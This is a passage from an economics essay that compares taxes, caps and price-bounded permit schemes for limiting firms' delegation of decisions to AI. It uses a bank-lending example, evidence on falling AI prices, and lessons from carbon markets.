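Here m is the slope of the total harm, now and later, from delegating one more point today. If φ is zero, this is Weitzman's rule. If φ is one half or more, a cap is better than a tax no matter how flat the harm curve is.

If the bank's dependence fades by 10% a year, the interest rate is 5% and the regulator revises the policy every year, their equations give a φ of just under 0.2 for a permanent improvement in AI. The slope m is about 0.04, so the tax is still clearly better than the cap. But this assumes that banks adopt the improvement at once. If they adopt only a third of it in the first year, this year's private value rises by a third as much, while the later dependence is the same. φ then triples to just over 0.5, which makes the cap better than the tax.

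Karp and Traeger get similarly close results for carbon. In their main scenario, a quantity limit is better than a tax if firms adopt less than 30% of an invention within five years, and they estimate from patent data that firms adopt about 30%. When they lower the discount rate from 1.5% to 0.5%, which gives more weight to the future, the quantity limit is always better. They conclude only that the case for taxes is weaker than most economists had thought, not that quantity limits are generally better for the climate.

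Fast adoption of AI could weaken the effect. A bank can start using a new model within weeks, whereas a power company takes years to replace its plants, so the share adopted in the first year may be high. The effect also depends on later regulators allowing more delegation when it becomes more valuable. If a government could credibly promise never to raise its cap, better AI would not lead to more dependence later, and the effect would disappear.

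### Would a state that lived on AI taxes still need its citizens?

A tax may affect human control through the money it raises as well as through the delegation it prevents. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. It compares such a state to a rentier state, which lives on oil or another resource instead of taxing its residents. Such a government doesn't need an educated and productive population for revenue, and it can spend the money on keeping the army and the elite loyal.

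Paying people an income out of AI taxes wouldn't restore the balance, because people would depend on the state for their living and the state would no longer need their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would be relying on their political influence to make up for lost economic influence while their political influence was also shrinking.

Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison with oil states and draw the opposite conclusion. They want governments to pass a token tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. They write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries. Both are also monarchies whose citizens have little political power, so they are better examples of lost influence than of lost income. Norway fits the argument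 for acting early. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one while earning a great deal from oil. One country doesn't prove much, but it suggests that oil money does less damage where voters already firmly control the government.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents taxes as a protection, because they could keep income flowing to people even if AI did all the work. There is good reason to agree. If wages collapse, so will revenue from taxes on wages, and the government will have to tax AI and its owners or leave people with nothing. The state becomes less dependent on its citizens because they lose their wages, which would happen with or without an automation tax. A tax high enough to slow automation would even help preserve the payrolls on which the state now relies.

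The warning is more convincing about a government that has come to depend on the revenue. In the earlier bank example, revenue peaks at a tax of 50, and raising the tax to 90 to match the harm would cost the government $1.6 million a year. A finance ministry with schools and pensions to pay for would have a strong reason to argue that the harm was exaggerated.

A cap doesn't avoid the problem if the government auctions the permits, because it could raise the same $1.6 million by loosening the cap from 10 to 50. If it gave the permits away, it would gain no revenue from loosening the cap.

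For now, the revenue is too small to make any government dependent on it. Salinas's electricity tax, for example, would raise less than a tenth of 1% of what the US federal government collects. If the revenue became large, a law could require the government to divide it equally among all residents, so that the finance ministry couldn't spend it. But each resident's share would then grow with delegation until the revenue peaked, giving voters their own reason to oppose a stricter limit.

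## Can a tax or a cap keep up as AI gets cheaper?

In the bank example, the unknown part of the private value, θ, was as likely to be −20 as +20, so a tax of 40 and a cap of 60 were both right on average. But AI systems keep getting better and cheaper, which pushes θ up every year. A tax or a cap that suits this year's models may be far off in two years unless somebody revises it.

### If nobody revises the limit

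Suppose the private value of the next percentage point of delegation, in thousands of dollars, rises from 100 − d to 120 − d after one year and to 140 − d after two.

| Private value | Delegation if the tax stays at $40,000 | Tax needed to hold d at 60 | Permit price under a cap of 60 | Value the bank forgoes under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − d | 60% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0.8 million |
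| 120 − d | 80% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $1.6 million |
| 140 − d | 100% | $80,000 | $80,000 | $2.4 million |

After two years, the bank is delegating everything if the tax hasn't been revised. The cap still holds it to 60% without another vote by the legislature. But the value the bank gives up under the cap, and would regain from a repeal, has tripled since the start.

A tax that rises fast enough to hold delegation at 60% would meet the same resistance. Writing the increases into law in advance may not help. Canada's charge on consumers' fuel rose on a published schedule from C$20 a ton of carbon dioxide in 2019 to C$80 in 2024. It was due to reach C$170 in 2030, but the government set it to zero in April 2025.

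Albrecht adds in Economic Forces that the waste from a tax grows with the square of its rate. In the table, doubling the tax triples the bank's loss instead of quadrupling it, but only because the bank can't delegate more than 100% of its applications.

Whether d should stay at 60 depends on how the harm per point changes as delegation rises. If every point always does $40,000 of harm, the tax of 40 is still correct after two years, and the bank should delegate everything. The cap would then cost $2.4 million a year to prevent $1.6 million of harm. If the harm per point rises steeply, with the slope m = 2 used earlier, the best level of delegation rises only to 73%. Compared with that level, leaving the cap at 60 costs society $267,000 a year, and leaving the tax at 40 costs $1.07 million. With m = 0.5, the unrevised tax is better, costing $133,000 a year compared with $533,000 for the cap.

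Redistribution raises a similar difficulty. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a tax that compensates the workers AI can replace. The right rate depends on how productive AI is, and in one case it has to rise throughout the transition.

### A percentage of a falling price

The bank in the earlier example pays its AI supplier $10,000 per point, so even free AI would raise its private value only from 100 − d to 110 − d. An increase of 20 or 40 would require models that do the job better or rising pay for loan officers. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that on tasks of a length at which the best models succeed half the time, those models already cost about 3% as much as a person. A firm that saves 97% of the cost of a task has little more to gain from a price cut.

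Falling prices weaken a tax set as a percentage of the price much more than a fixed charge per token. The median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Over that period, a 10% tax would have fallen from $3 to less than five cents per million tokens, while a fixed charge of $3 would have risen from 10% of the price to more than 600%.

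Suppose the bank's AI bill falls by a factor of 13 in a year, from $10,000 to $769 per point, and the model gets no better. At the start, a tax of 400% of the bill holds d at 60, but a year later the rate has to be 6,400% to keep it there. A fixed charge per token has to rise much less, from the equivalent of $40,000 per point to about $49,000, to offset what the bank saves on its bill.

The fixed charge does better only if each decision still takes as many tokens as before. If a new model needs half as many, the charge on each point falls from $40,000 to $20,000. The bank's bill also halves, and it delegates 85% of its applications. Splitting text into longer tokens would also reduce the fixed charge, but it wouldn't reduce a percentage tax if the customer's bill stayed the same. Irwin and colleagues point out that the token count for the same sentence also varies between languages. They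 would set separate rates for different families of models, and they don't mind if the tax leads companies to use fewer tokens, because that saves energy. But a regulator who wanted to limit delegation would have to raise the charge each time the number of tokens per decision fell.

### How fast are prices falling?

The factor of 13 comes from Epoch AI, a research institute, which estimated in September 2026 how much the price of AI falls each year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch's Luke Emberson and David Roodman looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests in mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter. It fell fastest, by 66% a quarter, when the score had just become possible, and slowed to 32% a quarter two years later.

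These are costs per completed task, so they reflect the number of tokens a model uses. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* cites a difficult science question that cost $0.30 to answer at a certain level of accuracy in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. Emberson and Roodman warn that companies may train models to do well on the tests, and that real customers don't switch every time a cheaper model appears. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which also tracks the price of reaching a given test score, finds that it fell by a factor of five to ten per year.

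Prices across the whole market have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares posted prices per token for models of equal capability and finds that they fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. Existing models got only about 7% cheaper a year, and the rest of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. By this measure, prices did not fall between January and July 2026. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices in the previous six weeks.

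Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and withdrew an earlier finding that it had fallen. The new estimates are compatible with either a fall or a rise. They cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest prices, so they don't contradict Epoch.

The measure that matters for a tax depends on what the firm buys. A bank that needs a fixed standard of credit judgment can switch to the cheapest model that meets it, so its bill may fall at about the rate Epoch reports. A software company that always rents the best coding agents may see no fall in price per token. A percentage tax would therefore weaken fastest for routine decisions about large numbers of people, such as loans and job applications.

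### Can the regulator react in time?

One company's account of its own work suggests that delegation to AI can grow quickly. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures deserve some caution because people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models Epoch tested on its own staff's tasks in November met its standard for an employee. It also reports that computing capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year.

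A regulator who watched token prices would have had little warning of a change like Anthropic's, since Zhu's index was flat over nearly the same months. A tax on AI sales wouldn't have applied anyway, because Anthropic was using its own model.

Now suppose an agency can revise the bank's tax without new legislation. Once a year it checks how much the bank delegates and raises the tax by $1,000 for each percentage point above 60%. If the private value rises by $20,000 every year, the bank delegates 80% each year, because the tax is always one year behind. If the agency revises the tax every quarter and the private value rises by $5,000 a quarter, the bank delegates only 65%.

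The rule works this well only because the agency has correctly guessed how the bank responds. If the bank's private value falls half as fast with each point of delegation, a single shock of +20 raises delegation to 100%. The agency then raises the tax by $40,000, and delegation drops to 20%. The agency cuts the tax again, and delegation keeps swinging between 100% and 20%. Four years of data after South Korea's reform still left this kind of response very uncertain.

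In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no tax can stop a fast change. He was responding to Brian Slesinsky's proposal for a small charge on every call to a language model, published in Marginal Revolution's *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)* (2023). Slesinsky thought AI was fairly safe while a person read each answer before asking the next question, and he wanted to discourage people from letting models run in a loop.

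Mowshowitz mainly objects that tax authorities act over months or years, while a system that has got out of control could do its damage long before anyone noticed an unpaid bill. He also doubts that the tax would be large enough. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so unless the tax made up most of the cost of using a model, "at its theoretical best this buys you a small amount of time". Like Faivre and Cen, he worries that companies would switch to their own models to avoid the tax, and he adds that tax havens could sell untaxed AI services.

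The objection that a tax comes too late is right about an AI system that has escaped its owner, but it applies equally to a cap. A regulator who discovers next spring that a firm exceeded its quota would act no sooner than the tax office. The timing depends on whether the supplier can refuse service before the limit is crossed, which it could do under a cap or under a tax that customers had to pay in advance. An annual tax bill may be soon enough for a bank that hands its lending to AI in the course of a year.

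Mowshowitz's objection to the size of the charge applies only to a tax, and the price figures since 2023 support it. He adds that a fixed charge per call would push people toward fewer, larger calls to the most powerful model available, because each call would have to be worth the charge. He would rather tax the training of models, at a rate that rises faster than their size. Large training runs are easier to find than millions of small uses, and an inspector who finds a model in use can ask whether its maker paid the tax. Such a tax could delay the better models that move the bank from 100 − d to 120 − d, but it wouldn't raise the cost of one more loan decision by an existing model.

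Slesinsky also suggested a minimum reaction time for AI systems, so that people could follow what the systems were doing. This cap on speed needs no adjustment when prices fall. Mowshowitz objects that larger models are already slower, so the rule would hold back small models more than capable ones, and that anyone running an open model could remove the delay.

### A cap with a price floor and ceiling

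A government can combine a fixed price with a fixed quantity. In *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed tradable permits with a penalty for exceeding them and a reward for leaving them unused. Nobody would pay more for a permit than the penalty or sell one for less than the reward, so the penalty sets a ceiling on the permit price and the reward sets a floor.

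Suppose the bank with θ = ±20 has a cap of 60, and the government sells extra permits at $50,000 and buys back unused ones at $30,000. When θ is +20, the 60th point is worth $60,000 to the bank, more than the price of a permit. The bank buys ten extra permits and stops at 70%, where the next point is worth $50,000. When θ is −20, it sells ten permits back and delegates 50%. Delegation changes by 10 points in each case, compared with 20 under the tax of 40 and none under the plain cap.

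Under the hybrid, society is on average $125,000 better off than under the plain cap if m = 0.5, and $50,000 better off if m = 2. A regulator who knew θ could have gained $133,000 or $67,000, respectively, so the hybrid comes close to the best possible result in both cases. The regulator doesn't have to know in advance whether the harm rises slowly or steeply. The plain tax does better only if the harm hardly rises.

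This works because the floor and ceiling were designed for a shock of about 20. If θ is +40, the bank keeps buying permits at $50,000 until it delegates 90% of its applications. With m = 0.5, that is close to the ideal of 87%. With m = 2, the ideal is 73%, and the hybrid does $150,000 worse than the plain cap. If the bank can no longer take over from the model once it delegates 70%, as in the earlier threshold example, then 90% is well past that point.

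If AI improved steadily, θ would eventually pass +10. Above that level, the permit price stays at the ceiling and the hybrid works as a tax of $50,000. At θ = +50 the bank delegates everything, although the limit is still written into law as a 60% cap.

The reverse design is a tax with a hard cap above it. Suppose the bank pays $40,000 per point and may never delegate more than 70%. In an ordinary year it is mostly the tax that limits delegation, and the cap keeps delegation from exceeding 70% when AI turns out much better than expected. The table shows each design's average gain over the plain cap for θ = ±20, in thousands of dollars a year.

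| Rule | Gain if m = 0.5 | Gain if m = 2 | Delegation if θ is +40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 60 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Tax of 40 | 100 | −200 | 100% |
| Cap of 60, permit price kept between 30 and 50 | 125 | 50 | 90% |
| Tax of 40, hard cap of 70 | 112.5 | −75 | 70% |
| Cap of 60, floor of 30, only ten extra permits at 50 | 125 | 50 | 70% |

The tax with a hard cap is safe against the large shock, but it is a poor choice when harm rises steeply, because the bank still cuts delegation too far when θ is −20. The policy in the last row avoids both problems by limiting how many extra permits the government sells at the price ceiling. When those run out, the permit price rises to the value of the 70th point, which is $70,000 if θ is +40. The limit on delegation then holds only if the government is willing to let the price go that high.

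*Quantities with Prices* (2022) goes further and recommends letting the supply of permits rise smoothly with their price. The price could equal the harm done by the next point, as in Kaplow and Shavell's rising tax. If m = 2 and θ is +40, the bank then reaches the ideal result, 73% at a price of about $67,000, without anyone having to change the schedule.

How steep the price schedule should be also depends on whether firms face the same cost surprises. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (2010) finds that the best price schedules for individual polluters are steeper when costs across the industry are more uncertain. Banks that rent the same few AI models would face this shared uncertainty. The more inventive pricing schemes economists have proposed are rarely used, according to the article.

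### What happened in carbon markets

Simpler hybrids have operated in carbon markets for more than a decade. California set a price floor of $10 a ton for its first permit auction in 2012 and has raised it by 5% plus inflation every year. In May 2016, when a lawsuit threatened the program, buyers took only about a tenth of the permits on offer. The state kept the rest, so the price didn't collapse. The auction in May 2025 again closed at the floor, which had reached $25.87. The price ceiling that year was about $95, far above anything buyers had paid.

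The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a market for power plants in the northeastern United States, has a limited reserve like the ten extra permits in the bank example. In March 2024, buyers bought all 8.4 million permits in that year's reserve at $16 each. With the reserve empty, the price reached $25.75 by September. The reserve could only add a known number of permits, which delayed the increase by a few months.

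The European Union adjusts the supply of permits based on how many are unused, rather than on their price. A recession had left so many unused that the price stayed below €10 for most of 2012 to 2017. Since 2019, a reserve has withdrawn up to 24% of the permits in circulation each year when there are too many. The price passed €100 in February 2023, fell to nearly €50 a year later, and was mostly between €60 and €85 in 2025. The reserve and tighter climate targets helped reduce the surplus, but the reserve did not stabilize the price.

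The main problem in these markets has been low prices, because recessions and cheaper clean energy reduced demand for permits. Better AI would increase demand for permits to delegate, so price ceilings and reserves would matter more than floors. Floors have a long record, but the American power-plant market is one of the few places where buyers have exhausted a reserve.

Carbon markets also let firms save permits for later years. This does little harm to the climate, because a ton of carbon dioxide has much the same effect whether it is emitted this year or next. But a bank that used only 50 of its 60 annual permits for four years could save 40 and delegate everything in the fifth. A single year above the threshold might be enough for it to lose the staff who could take over from the AI. Permits to delegate should therefore expire every year. A regulator then couldn't copy the European rule,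 because there would be no saved permits to measure, and would have to adjust the supply of permits based on their price.

### A tax that follows wages

The legal scholars Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell propose a tax that can become a subsidy. According to TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*, they start from the observation that even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. In their economic model, a tax designed for AI that replaces workers causes large losses if AI assists them instead. A subsidy designed for AI that assists workers also causes large losses if AI replaces them.

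They would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidize it when real wages rise. Of the policies they compare, only this one leaves people better off in both cases. They also think people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up should both be willing to accept it in advance, since each side expects the evidence to support its view. The government would first remove the tax advantages of using machines instead of workers. It would then introduce a national sales tax on AI use, and an independent labor-market body would link the rate to unemployment caused by AI or to the change in real wages.

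*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) suggests that the government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider moving to manual ones. Casar's bill instead uses the unemployment rate as its signal.

The monthly wage statistics available for such rules can mislead, because average pay can rise when low-paid people lose their jobs. In April 2020, when about 20 million Americans were laid off, average hourly pay rose by almost 5%. If AI replaced the lowest-paid workers first, a rule based on average wages could subsidize AI during the layoffs. To avoid this, the labor-market body would have to follow the same people over time and include those who had lost all their pay.

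Unemployment caused by AI is even harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how many people would be out of work without AI. A bank that closes branches in a recession and never reopens them may have replaced the staff with a model or lost customers. To tell these cases apart, the body would need to know which firms had automated which tasks. The purchasing records that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using would show that a bank had bought access to a model, but not how many loan decisions it left to the model.

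The bigger problem for human control is that wages don't measure it. Suppose a model lets each loan officer handle ten times as many applications, and the officers' pay goes up. The rule would reduce the tax and might replace it with a subsidy. The bank in the original example would go from delegating 60% of its applications to delegating all of them, with its officers approving whatever the model proposed.

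A regulator could keep Choi and Connell's idea but tie the tax to a different signal. The tax could rise when AI makes a larger share of decisions, or when reviewers catch fewer of the errors that inspectors plant in their queues. Firms would have to report AI's share of decisions, and inspectors would have to collect the reviewers' catch rate. Neither measure has a monthly series like those for wages and unemployment.
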